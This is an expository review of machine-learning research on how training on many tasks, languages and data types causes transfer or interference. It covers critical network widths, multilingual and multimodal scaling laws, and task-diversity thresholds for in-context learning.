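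The rare task also shows interference in the sense defined earlier. A network of width 1 can learn it perfectly when trained only on that task, so at widths 1 to 4 joint training makes the network worse at the rare task than a single-task baseline of the same width. At width 5 the joint network matches the baseline, but it can never beat it. Joint training also hurts the common task at width 5, where the loss is 0.221. A network of that width trained only on the common task would keep the task's fifth feature and have a loss of 0.181.

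Rarer tasks need wider networks. With the same feature strengths, a task that makes up 1 example in 100 needs width 10, and one that makes up 1 in 10,000 needs width 100. Developers can lower the critical width by increasing the rare task's share of the training data. If it made up 30% of examples, width 2 would be enough. An ability could therefore appear suddenly in a new model no larger than the old one, because its developer included more of the relevant data. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding such data may be cheaper than enlarging the model.

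### How wide networks retain rare tasks

The theorem describes the best network of a given width, but training has to find that network from occasional examples of the rare task, with many updates on common tasks in between. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single unit that two tasks share. Once the common task dominates the unit, G updates on that task shrink what the unit has learned of the rare task to about e^(−2ηG) of its previous size, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, about 67% is left after 20 updates on the common task and 14% after 100.

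Width helps because a task stops producing large updates once the network has learned it. The paper proves that the size of the common tasks' combined gradient is at most

2√(μδ)

where μ is the highest utility among their features and δ is the part of their loss that the network could still remove. If extra width cuts δ to a hundredth, the limit on the gradient falls to a tenth. The common tasks then disturb the rest of the network much less, and what it has learned of the rare task can survive until the next example arrives.

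To separate this effect from frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a set number of steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, which kept its overall share of training the same. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned a little of the task from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but they hurt narrow ones far more.

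### The test on language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OLMo, a family of openly published language models. They trained models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two artificial tasks. Both tasks used a hundred random tokens, each assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to indicate whether the first had the lower number. In the addition task, it had to produce the token for the sum of the two numbers, dropping any hundreds. The researchers kept back half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model could not pass by memorising.

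The number of inserted examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks from rarer examples, and they answered unseen pairs correctly instead of just memorising the pairs in the training data. On addition, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies got unseen pairs right. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches gave worse results than inserting one in every batch, though the total was the same.

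Huang and colleagues also compared gradients in the part of the network most involved in the comparison task. In the model with 20 million parameters, the gradient from ordinary text had an average cosine of 0.10 with the direction that would improve the task, and it varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with a billion parameters, the average was almost exactly zero. The researchers attribute the small model's positive average to chance overlaps that disturb the task's own weak signal, not to useful transfer.

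These results support the mechanism in real language models, but they can't show how sharply an ability arrives as models grow. The test used only five model sizes, and the number of parameters grew about thirteenfold between two consecutive sizes. The inserted tasks were also unrelated to the surrounding text, so ordinary training was unlikely to help with them. Huang and colleagues add that they did not test larger models or unusually long training, and that their mechanism works alongside others, such as larger models learning more from each example.

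### Sharp steps and gradual ones

An earlier theory, proposed by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, reached a similar conclusion about averages. It holds that models learn many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, roughly in order of how often they are needed in the training data. The researchers trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some common and some rare. Networks solved each puzzle only above a certain rough size, but the average loss fell along a smooth curve. The steps appeared in the loss on individual puzzles, so pass-or-fail scoring could not have created them.

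The results were less clear-cut in language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, where some individual word predictions improved abruptly at one size but most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a prediction improves abruptly when it depends on one skill and gradually when it depends on many. By the same reasoning, the ability to retrieve an obscure fact could appear suddenly, while the ability to write a good report, which draws on hundreds of skills, would improve gradually.

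The theorem of Huang and colleagues concerns a linear network, which does best by keeping N whole features. Real networks may not keep or drop features so cleanly. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied networks that store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. When overlap is strong, the network represents every feature to some extent, and its errors come from interference between features. This interference shrinks in proportion to 1/width. In such a network, a rare ability could improve gradually as width grows instead of appearing at a critical width.

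Liu and colleagues found strong overlap in four families of open language models, whose loss also fell at close to the predicted rate. This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, because the measurements concern the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, and a matching rate does not establish what makes loss fall in the rest of the network. In large language models, some rare abilities could plausibly improve gradually and others only past a threshold.

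### When many tasks would jump together

In the model of Huang and colleagues, broad competence would arrive suddenly only if many tasks had nearly the same critical width. But in their experiments the task frequencies varied, so the critical widths were spread out. In the simplest version, each extra unit of width added one task.

Suppose the worked example had twenty rare tasks instead of one, each with frequency 0.0025 and one feature of strength 1. If the twenty features are all different, the network has room for the first at width 20 and the last at width 39. A developer who trained models only at widths 19 and 39 would see all twenty abilities appear at once, even though models at the widths in between would have gained them gradually.

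The twenty tasks could instead all rely on the same feature. Huang and colleagues did not study this case, but their equations cover it. The feature's utility is the sum of its value to each task, which is again 0.05. The network then learns all twenty tasks at width 5, and the total loss still falls only from 0.260 to 0.210. A shared skill would thus arrive earlier than twenty separate ones and bring many abilities at once. This is a simple version of the first three premises in the argument for sudden generality. It depends on the network failing at many tasks without the shared skill and needing little else to do them once it has that skill.

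The original model explains why larger networks suffer less interference, but because its tasks share no features, it doesn't explain why learning one task would make a network better at another. It also cannot by itself produce a crossover, the scale at which a joint model overtakes its single-task baseline, though experiments with real languages have measured crossovers.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) constructed a case of strong positive transfer. Their networks received strings of 64 ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to tell whether a particular group of four digits contained an odd number of ones. In a fifth task, it had to do the same for all sixteen digits together. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the fifth within two billion examples. None of the 40 trained on the fifth task alone did,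 even though every example they saw came from that task. This is probably because a network can work out the four simple answers first and then combine them, which is much easier than discovering a rule about sixteen digits directly.

Here a network gains an ability by training on other tasks and makes no visible progress without them. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that developers can train good specialists in many fields without broad data; self-driving cars, for example, do not need to learn from large collections of text. Only one task in the experiment depended on the four simpler ones. The experiment shows that a network can fail to learn a task without its prerequisites and succeed with them, but it does not show that hundreds of useful abilities depend on the same prerequisite.

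## Scaling experiments with many languages and tasks

If limited capacity causes much of the interference between tasks, that interference should weaken as models grow. Researchers can test this by training joint models and single-task baselines at several sizes and measuring how the performance gap between them changes.

OpenAI made an early comparison of this kind with Whisper, a set of models ranging from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* describes a training set of 680,000 hours of audio, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of foreign speech paired with English translations. Small joint models did worse than English-only ones at equal compute, but joint models improved faster as compute grew, so the largest did better. OpenAI measured this on English test sets that neither kind of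 model had trained on.

Whisper's results in other languages suggest that transfer did not remove the need for data in the language itself. The error rate halved with each sixteenfold increase in a language's own training audio, and on logarithmic scales the amount of audio accounted for 83% of the variation in error rate between languages. This comparison would not reveal a benefit that every language received equally. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than their amounts of audio would predict. All four have distinctive scripts and are distantly related to most of the training languages, so they may have benefited less from transfer. The researchers also suggest that the cause could be poor data or an unsuitable way of splitting the text into tokens.

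For translation into English, a language's own data accounted for only 24% of the variation. Translation might depend more on what languages have in common, but labelling errors explain at least part of the low figure. Most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh, for example, were English.

### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues ran a much larger test on written language. *ATLAS* (2025) draws on 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, more than 400 training languages and 48 test languages. Its transfer score, introduced earlier, can be written as

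score = (2d − T) / d

Here d is the number of tokens the one-language model has read, usually 42 billion, and T is the number the two-language model needs to match it. If it needs 63 billion, the score is (84 − 63)/42 = +0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the score is (84 − 105)/42 = −0.5. Since only half of those tokens are in the target language, the score also shows how much target-language text the second language saves or costs:

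| Tokens the two-language model needs | Tokens in the target language | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 21 billion | +1 |
| 63 billion | 31.5 billion | +0.5 |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 |
| 105 billion | 52.5 billion | −0.5 |

A score of +1 means that text in the second language helps as much as the same amount of text in the target language. A two-language model outperforms a one-language model trained on the same total amount of text only if its score is above +1.

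Longpre and colleagues present 1,444 scores for 38 languages in a 38 × 38 matrix. They measured only about 80 of these directly, using models with 2 billion parameters. For the rest, they took a model already trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time and recorded how its loss on the others changed. A statistical model then estimated the scores from those changes. Its estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the measured scores.

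Most pairs in the matrix interfere. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for languages that don't. By the formula above, a model with these scores would need about 94 and 100 billion tokens, respectively, instead of 84 billion. Sharing a script had a larger effect than belonging to the same language family. Longpre and colleagues infer that much of the transfer comes from shared pieces of words. If so, the transfer would be weak evidence for a general skill behind many languages. But shared scripts cannot explain all of the transfer, since English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 in the main matrix, and Hebrew, which has its own script, was among them for 11.

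Transfer also often differed by direction. Across all pairs, the correlation between the A-to-B score and the B-to-A score was −0.11, so one barely predicts the other. Related languages such as French and Spanish, or Russian and Ukrainian, helped each other about equally, while Chinese and Farsi did not. English seems to help other languages more than they help it, since training on many languages raised the compute needed to reach a given loss more for English than for any other language tested. Siboni and Rostami's neuroscience exercises showed a similar asymmetry on a much smaller scale.

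Larger models had better transfer scores, mostly because there was less interference between languages. The transfer score from Spanish to Portuguese, already positive in small models, rose modestly as models grew. The score from English to Chinese started well below zero and rose towards zero. Longpre and colleagues describe both changes as steady. It was clear early in training which language pairs did well.

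### The cost of adding languages

A model that serves many languages has to share its capacity among them, and its loss in each one tends to rise as developers add more. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it with 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages at 11 model sizes, then fitted this law for the loss in one language:

L = L∞ + A·K^0.11 / N^α + B·K^−0.04 / D^β

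K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. As languages are added, the loss from limited capacity grows slowly (exponent 0.11), while the loss from limited data shrinks slightly (exponent −0.04) because text in other languages partly makes up for the shortage.

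Suppose a developer wants to serve four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them. The capacity term grows by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 1.16, and the model needs about 1.4 times as many parameters to bring it back down. The data term shrinks to 4^−0.04, or about 0.95, of its former size, which lets the developer use 32% less text per language. With four times the languages, the total comes to 4 × 0.685 = 2.74 times as much text. InfoQ (2026) reports the parameter and text figures for a doubling, and the same formula gives the last row of this table:

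| Languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | 17% less | × 1.96 |
| × 4 | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | 32% less | × 3.84 |
| × 10 | × 1.75 | × 5.3 | 47% less | × 9.3 |

Compute grows almost as fast as the number of languages. Four separate models, each serving as many languages as the original, would take four times the compute, and one joint model covering all those languages takes only 4% less. The joint model's main advantage is size, since it has 1.4 times the original number of parameters while the four separate models together have four times as many. Judged by loss, the gain from training languages together seems to come more from fitting them into fewer parameters than from the languages strongly helping one another.

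The law fit fairly well, accounting for at least 87% of the variation. But a smooth formula can't represent a sudden change, so a good fit shows only that any jumps in the average losses were small or rare. The law also assumes equal amounts of text from every language and ignores the effect of repeating text, which matters for languages with little text.

### When a crossover occurs

Whether the law predicts a crossover depends on the baseline. Suppose first that the joint model and a one-language model have the same number of parameters and read the same amount of text in the target language. The joint model's loss minus the one-language model's is then

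A(K^0.11 − 1)/N^α − B(1 − K^−0.04)/D^β

The first part is the penalty for sharing capacity, which shrinks as the model grows. The second part is the benefit of the other languages' text, which does not depend on model size. At some size the benefit exceeds the penalty, and the joint model performs better. The multipliers in the table imply that α is about 0.45, so each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the penalty to roughly a third. The gap falls at the same pace through the crossover, where it changes sign.

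If both models are trained on the same total amount of text, the joint model gets only 1/K as much in the target language. Its loss from limited data then also rises with the number of languages, and under this law it doesn't catch up at any size. Whisper's largest joint models did slightly better than English-only models even at equal total compute, so the law can't hold everywhere. One possible reason is that Whisper's joint models went through their audio two or three times, while an English-only model with the same compute would have repeated its smaller collection more often.

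*ATLAS* also reports a crossover in the other direction. Longpre and colleagues took the model trained on 420 languages, trained it further on a single language, and compared it with a new model trained only on that language. Both had 2 billion parameters. The multilingual model started well ahead, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers had no clear explanation. Broad training therefore helped when text in the target language was limited but hurt when it was plentiful. These token counts exclude the trillion tokens already used to train the multilingual model, so the benefit would be smaller for a developer who had to train one first.

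*ATLAS* includes a second formula that can forecast the loss of larger multilingual models. It counts text in other languages partially towards the target language's training data. On the largest models, which the researchers left out of the fit, the formula accounted for 89% of the variation in loss, while a standard formula that counted only target-language text did worse than guessing the average. Forecasting a new language mixture was harder. The formula accounted for 82% of the variation when it had separate weights for the most common partner languages, but only 66% when it treated all other languages alike.

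### Interference in translation

An earlier study found a crossover in machine translation at much smaller sizes. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained models to translate between English and up to 15 other languages, mostly from English. They measured interference as

(loss of the one-pair model − loss of the joint model) / loss of the one-pair model

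so a negative value means that the joint model did worse. In one comparison, a single language supplied 15 million of 75 million sentence pairs. Interference was severe in models with 11 and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At about 705 million, the joint model did significantly better than the model that learned only that language.

The model size at which the crossover occurred depended on the amount of Spanish data. A model with 176 million parameters and 15.2 million Spanish sentence pairs behaved almost exactly like one with 44 million parameters and 3.8 million pairs. Both had about 12 parameters per Spanish pair, and both went from gain to loss at the same ratio of other languages to Spanish. Forecasting the crossover from model size alone could therefore be wrong by a factor of four or more. Each of the four tested sizes was also four times the one before it, which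 is too wide a gap to show whether the change between them was smooth.

Large models could benefit from a great deal of data in other languages. When the largest model trained on 3.8 million Spanish pairs and 32 times as many pairs in other languages, its loss on Spanish was more than 10% lower than that of a model trained only on Spanish. The Spanish-only model may have been a weak baseline, because training lasted up to 100,000 steps of 256,000 tokens. It would have repeated its sentences many times, while the joint model kept training on new ones.

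The choice of other languages made little difference. With the full Spanish dataset, French helped no more than Chinese did. Related languages had some advantage only when Spanish had just 118,000 pairs. Splitting a fixed amount of other data among 14 languages instead of one also helped only slightly. These results seem at odds with the effect of shared script in *ATLAS*. A likely reason is that Shaham and colleagues used only translation from English in these comparisons, so any two tasks shared English, however different the other languages were.

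Their last experiments varied the training mixture. Developers often show a model extra examples from languages with little data, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. A temperature of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and higher values bring the languages closer to equal shares. Earlier work had mostly used 5, but in the two larger models 1 or 2 was often better, both for languages with little data and for those with a lot. Some of the interference in older studies may therefore have come from badly chosen proportions, which a developer could fix without a larger model.

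### Interference that size may not cure

The task in these studies, predicting text, is similar for every language. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, looked at more varied tasks. They trained T5, a Google language model that handles every task by reading and writing text, on two collections of tasks. GLUE contains tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. DecaNLP adds translation, summarising and answering questions about a passage.

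On DecaNLP, joint training raised the average score from 56.1 to 60.5, although translation got slightly worse. Mueller and colleagues report an average loss of nearly 2.5% on GLUE, but their results on individual tasks are less negative than that. In the version of T5 that shares all its parameters, five of the nine GLUE scores fell, none by more than 1.7 points, and four rose. The largest rise was from 59.3 to 68.5 on RTE, a small set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Scores fell by about 1.6 points on MNLI, a much larger set of the same kind. Training on MNLI probably helped the model on RTE, much as training on English can help a model with a language that has little text.

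Mueller and colleagues also gave each task its own output layers and found similar transfer, so sharing every parameter was not the main problem. Differences between the tasks' gradients rarely predicted which tasks would do worse, in line with the doubts about gradient conflict described earlier. Task labels mattered more, since the RTE score dropped to 51.0, about what guessing would give, when the researchers removed the short tag identifying the task. This interference comes from ambiguity about the task, and a larger model would not necessarily remove it.

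The clearest evidence against relying on model size to prevent negative transfer comes from *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (Li, Ju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used data from YouTube, where each task was to predict whether a user belonged to a particular community. They picked four tasks at random and trained each with one other task at a time. Some partners helped and others hurt each of the four tasks. The researchers then took the most harmful partner for one task and widened the shared network from 32 units to 2,048. Joint training hurt the task at every width they tested.

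They attribute the harm to the way these networks pass information along the links between users. Communities have different patterns of links, so a method that suits one may mislead the model about another. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment on width used only one pair, chosen because it showed the strongest harm, and training covered only about a tenth of the users. The experiment shows that extra width doesn't always prevent the harm, but it can't show how often width fails. This result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' proof that a wide enough network can keep every task's own answer, because training on limited data may not find that solution.

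In the same study, tasks that each helped the target on their own did not always help when the researchers combined them. A matrix like the one in *ATLAS* could therefore be accurate for every pair of languages and still give a wrong forecast for a mixture of fifty.

### Mixing text, images and speech

Images and speech differ from text more than French differs from Russian, so they make a harder test. Recent work on mixing them starts from a formula that Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, it contains a fixed benefit from combining two types of data and a cost from competition between them, which depends on model size and the amount of data. In outline:

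joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + competition

C is the fixed benefit. Competition shrinks as the model and its dataset grow, and the joint model pulls ahead once competition falls below C, a point Aghajanyan and colleagues called the competition barrier. In the formula, the advantage grows smoothly on both sides of this point, although the name suggests an obstacle that a model breaks through.

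Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, reported a larger set of experiments in October 2026. They trained models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens of text, images and speech, in 268 runs. These were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. For each type of data, the researchers estimated how much the others changed the value of its tokens:

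effective tokens = actual tokens × e^(v × h)

Here h is the share of the mixture taken up by the other type, and v is positive for transfer and negative for interference. Images had v = −0.558 for text. If images make up half the mixture, each text token is then worth e^(−0.279), or 0.76 of a token in text-only training. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Data the model is learning | Other half of the mixture | Value of each token |
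|---|---|---|
| Text | Images | 0.76 |
| Images | Text | 0.75 |
| Speech | Images | 0.67 |
| Speech | Text | 0.95 |

Speech had no reliable effect on text or images, so transfer is asymmetric here too. In a separate estimate, each of the three types of data lost some of the model's capacity to the others. When speech made up a tenth of the mixture, the model learned speech as if it had only 19% of its parameters. The figure was 47% for images and 66% for text.

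Khandelwal and colleagues got a different result for images when they refitted part of their formula separately for predicting a caption from an image and for predicting an image from a caption. Text helped with captions (v = +0.400) and hurt image generation (v = −0.716). In an even mixture with text, a token would be worth 1.22 for understanding images and 0.70 for producing them. The single loss for images had combined positive transfer and interference, and the result looked like interference alone. Describing an image draws on knowledge of language in a way that producing one may not, which would explain the difference.

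The two formulas make different predictions about larger models. Aghajanyan and colleagues' fixed benefit means that a joint model can overtake separate ones. In the newer formula, text and images in general interfere with each other at every scale, and growth only reduces the harm. A joint model could still overtake on captions, where extra text adds to the effective data. The choice of equation therefore partly determines whether the fit allows a crossover, and only experiments near the predicted crossover can settle the question.

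Khandelwal and colleagues checked their formula on three runs not used to fit it, including a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the actual ones. The exception was the text loss of a model that switched from text alone to mostly images and speech. That loss jumped and did not settle. The formula worked well for larger models but less well when the training mixture changed abruptly.

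### Skills that average loss can hide

The crossovers in speech, translation and mixed data look gradual as far as the tests can show. Joint models go from worse, to about level, to better over a wide range of sizes, and the *ATLAS* scores improve steadily. This is evidence against one route to sudden generality, in which tasks don't help each other until models reach some size and then all start helping at once. It is weaker evidence about individual skills, because averages can hide jumps in them.

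A model can learn a skill suddenly without a noticeable change in its average loss. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 4/10,000, or 0.0004. When Khandelwal and colleagues repeated runs from different random starting points, the loss varied by up to 0.3%. At a typical text loss of 2.5, that is 0.0075, almost twenty times the effect of the new skill. Even a dozen such skills learned in a single step could leave the loss curve visibly unchanged.

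Languages that share an alphabet can also lower each other's loss through common spellings, without necessarily making the model better at reasoning in either. None of the language studies here tested whether a model could use in Swahili, say, the mathematics it learned in English, and their losses don't measure this.

Ma and Narayanan found an abrupt change by measuring such a skill separately. They gave small networks pictures of four handwritten digits and recordings of four spoken ones. The network had to report the first digit from the picture, the second from the recording, and the third from either, since it was the same in both. For the fourth, it had to add the pictured and spoken digits and give the last digit of the sum, which neither source alone gives any clue to. For example, if the picture shows a 7 and the recording contains a 5, the answer is 2.

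Some training examples contained both a picture and a recording, and others contained only one. The loss on the first three answers fell from the start. The loss on the sum stayed at chance until the network had seen about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. A network that saw each pair ten times would therefore need about 4,000 different pairs. Adding more unpaired pictures or recordings improved the other answers but did not help with the sum. Because the researchers measured loss, strict pass-or-fail scoring can't have produced the threshold.

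The overall loss averaged only four answers, so its plateau and second fall were visible. In a model that learns thousands of tasks, the same change would be far too small to see. Ma and Narayanan found a similar threshold when they trained an existing model of 210 million parameters to check sentences against two photographs, but its position varied widely between runs. Half the runs would leave chance level by about 2,550 pairs, and some never did. They found no threshold on a third task, where the question's wording alone often gave away the answer.

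The experiments are small and kept the size of each model fixed. They show a threshold in the amount of a particular kind of data, which a developer could cross by collecting more pairs without enlarging the model.

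## Experiments on how many training tasks a model needs before it can solve new ones

Ma and Narayanan's networks crossed a threshold in the amount of one kind of data. Other researchers have looked for a threshold in task diversity by training networks of a fixed size on more and more tasks from a single family. Past a certain number of tasks, the networks can solve new ones from the same family. These results are the closest laboratory work on transfer has come to showing general ability arrive suddenly, although the families are narrow.

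### Learning a task from the prompt

If a prompt lists a few English words with their Italian translations and then one more English word, a language model can often translate it. The model infers the task from the examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Linear regression offers a version that researchers can control completely. Each task is a hidden list of numbers, or weight vector, w. An input x is another list of the same length, and the right answer is

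y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + noise

The prompt contains several inputs with their answers, then an input without an answer. Each w defines a different task, and a network has to infer w from the examples to predict the missing answer well.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on regression tasks with eight weights and up to 16 examples per prompt. They drew a fixed set of random weight vectors for each training run and varied the size of the set between runs. The inputs and noise were new in every prompt. They then tested each network on its training tasks and on newly drawn weight vectors.

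In this setting the researchers could calculate the best possible predictions and compare the network with two ideal solvers. The specialised solver knows all the training tasks and assumes that every prompt comes from one of them. It averages the training vectors, and each vector's share of the average is proportional to

exp(−E / 2σ²)

where E is the vector's total squared error on the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. The general solver knows only that the weights follow a bell curve, and it estimates w from the prompt with a standard formula called ridge regression.

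Suppose each task has a single weight w, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only training tasks are w = −1 and w = 1. A prompt from a new task, w = 2, pairs an input of 1 with an output of 2, and an input of 2 with an output of 4. The squared errors on these examples total 45 for w = −1 and 5 for w = 1, so the specialised solver estimates w as almost exactly 1 and predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates w as 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7, which is close to the correct answer of 6.

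### From the training tasks to the whole family

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the specialised solver, doing very well on its training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its error on new tasks fell, and at around 32,000 tasks it matched the general solver. The change was smooth and took about nine doublings of the number of tasks, so anyone testing on new tasks would have anticipated it. Tests on the training tasks alone would have shown performance getting worse, because a general method does not use knowledge of which tasks are likely.

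Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by increasing the amount of data for each task. They doubled and quadrupled the 128 million prompts used in their standard run without adding tasks. With about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, the extra prompts made the transformer more like the specialised solver. With about 33,000 tasks or more, they made it more like the general one. The threshold therefore lies between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks.

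This is also why more data per task sharpens the transition. Extra data raises the error on new tasks when the number of training tasks is below the threshold and lowers it when the number is above, so the error falls more steeply around the threshold. The researchers infer that the change would be a sudden step with unlimited data per task, but their experiments can only show the curve getting steeper as data increases.

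For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks. Below the threshold, the network moved towards the general solver early in training and then away from it. Above the threshold, it kept moving closer, even when training lasted four times as long. A network trained on too few tasks can therefore develop an ability to solve new ones and then lose it.

The general solution is surprising because the specialised solver has a lower loss on the training tasks, so something other than the loss must favour the general one. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training has a built-in bias towards it. In line with this, weight decay, a setting that pushes parameters towards zero, lowered the threshold, though it also made performance worse. Adding layers or width to the smaller transformer raised the threshold. This is the reverse of the critical widths in Huang and colleagues'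 theory, where a wider network gains rare abilities. A larger network can store more separate tasks, so it may need more task diversity before it learns the general method.

### Why the threshold depends on dimension

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, worked out the transition mathematically for a simplified transformer. They let the number of weights per task, d, grow very large, and kept the number of training tasks, k, in proportion to it. Their measure of generality is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With long prompts, plentiful training data and almost no noise, this gap is

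gap = 1 − k/d if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

on a scale where 1 is the error from always answering zero. With 100 weights per task, the gap is 0.75 for 25 training tasks, 0.5 for 50 and zero from 100 onwards.

The ratio of 1 has a geometric explanation. Covering the 100 independent directions that a task can have takes 100 random weight vectors. With only 25 vectors, on average three-quarters of a new task's squared length lies in directions that the training tasks never required the network to use, and this part becomes error.

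In the theory, the gap shrinks steadily until k equals d and then stays at zero, so the curve has a corner at that threshold but no jump. With shorter prompts the corner is rounded, and well past it the gap falls roughly in proportion to d/k. To do as well on new tasks, a specialised solver would need a number of training tasks that grows exponentially with d.

In both experiment and theory, the threshold grows in proportion to the dimension. Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks with 8, 16 and 32 weights. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also reports that higher dimensions require more tasks. But the experimental thresholds are about 2,000 tasks per weight, while the theory predicts one. This is probably because a full transformer can represent the specialised solution exactly and Lu and colleagues' simplified network cannot, so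 the transformer needs more tasks before the general method outperforms the specialised one.

### A race between two solutions

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied this competition with artificial documents. Each document comes from one of D topics, and a topic is a fixed list of probabilities for the K words in the vocabulary. A network can predict the next word by learning all the topics and recognising which one it is reading. Or it can count the words so far and estimate the probability of word a as

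(number of times a has appeared + 1) / (number of words so far + K)

which works on any topic, including new ones.

Learning D topics over a vocabulary of K words takes about D × K words of training text, one for each probability. Learning the counting rule takes about K²/2G words, however many topics there are, where G is how much the rule improves on guessing all words equally. With a 32-word vocabulary and 512 topics, a network starts to specialise at about 16,000 words of text; with ten times as many topics, it starts at about 160,000. A network trained on many topics therefore learns the general counting rule first and uses it for a while, whereas one trained on few topics specialises before the rule can appear. Small transformers followed both predictions closely.

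On this account, generality is temporary. Given enough text, the network learns the actual topics and gets worse on new ones, unless something limits its parameters or its training. This seems to conflict with Raventós and colleagues' finding that more data made the network more general above the threshold. Limited size and training may have kept their networks in the temporary period, which would fit the effects of size and weight decay. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) instead hypothesises that above some level of diversity a network never switches to memorising. The dispute is unresolved, but in either case the threshold depends on the network and the amount of training as well as on the tasks, so there is no fixed number for a developer to look up.

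A single network may use both methods. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) reports both in one small transformer. The model represented familiar tasks along one set of internal directions and handled new ones along another set, nearly at right angles to the first. The directions for new tasks emerged only when training was diverse enough.

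### How widely the tasks are spread

Even a large number of tasks can be very similar to one another. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025), each task was a direction in space, or equivalently a point on a sphere. The researchers chose one point as a pole and trained each network only on tasks within a certain angle of it. A limit of 15 degrees kept the tasks similar, and a limit of 180 degrees let them cover the whole sphere. Some test tasks were almost directly opposite the pole.

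Networks trained on tasks from a region of less than about 120 degrees did well inside that region and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger regions did about equally well everywhere. The threshold stayed the same when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of dimensions or used networks with two, three or ten layers. It moved to about 135 degrees when they added noise or replaced regression with a classification task.

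The constant angle makes the result look more uniform than it is, because a 120-degree cap covers more of the sphere in higher dimensions. It covers 75% in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, where most of the experiments were run, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. The networks had therefore trained on nearly the whole range of tasks before they handled the rest. Handling the remaining 6% is still an achievement, since an ideal solver that knew the training region would never propose a task outside it. The tested angles were 15 degrees apart, which limits what the experiment can show about how sudden the change was. Some ability outside the training region had already appeared at 45 degrees.

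Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and how widely those tasks were spread over the sphere. Networks trained on few tasks failed on new tasks everywhere, while those trained on many tasks from a small region solved new tasks only within that region. Networks solved new tasks across the sphere only when their training tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

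In practice some kinds of task are also more common than others. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended Lu and colleagues' theory to regression tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. A generalised form of the transition still occurs, but passing it doesn't guarantee better results on every test. Greater diversity among the training tasks lowers the error when the test tasks resemble them, but can raise it when the test tasks lie mainly in directions in which the training tasks vary little. The theory's measure of mismatch between training and test tasks also predicted the rank order of a small nonlinear transformer's errors almost perfectly.

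### Beyond regression

Similar thresholds appear in symbolic tasks. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) describes small language models that were each trained on a million examples of applying replacement rules to strings of characters. Models that saw fewer than 300 different rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,300 examples per rule. Models that saw 1,000 or more always did, and the change was very sharp at around 400. A follow-up, *Only-IF* (2024), reports a transition at around the same number when many of the examples contained nothing to replace and the model also had to recognise when a rule did not apply.

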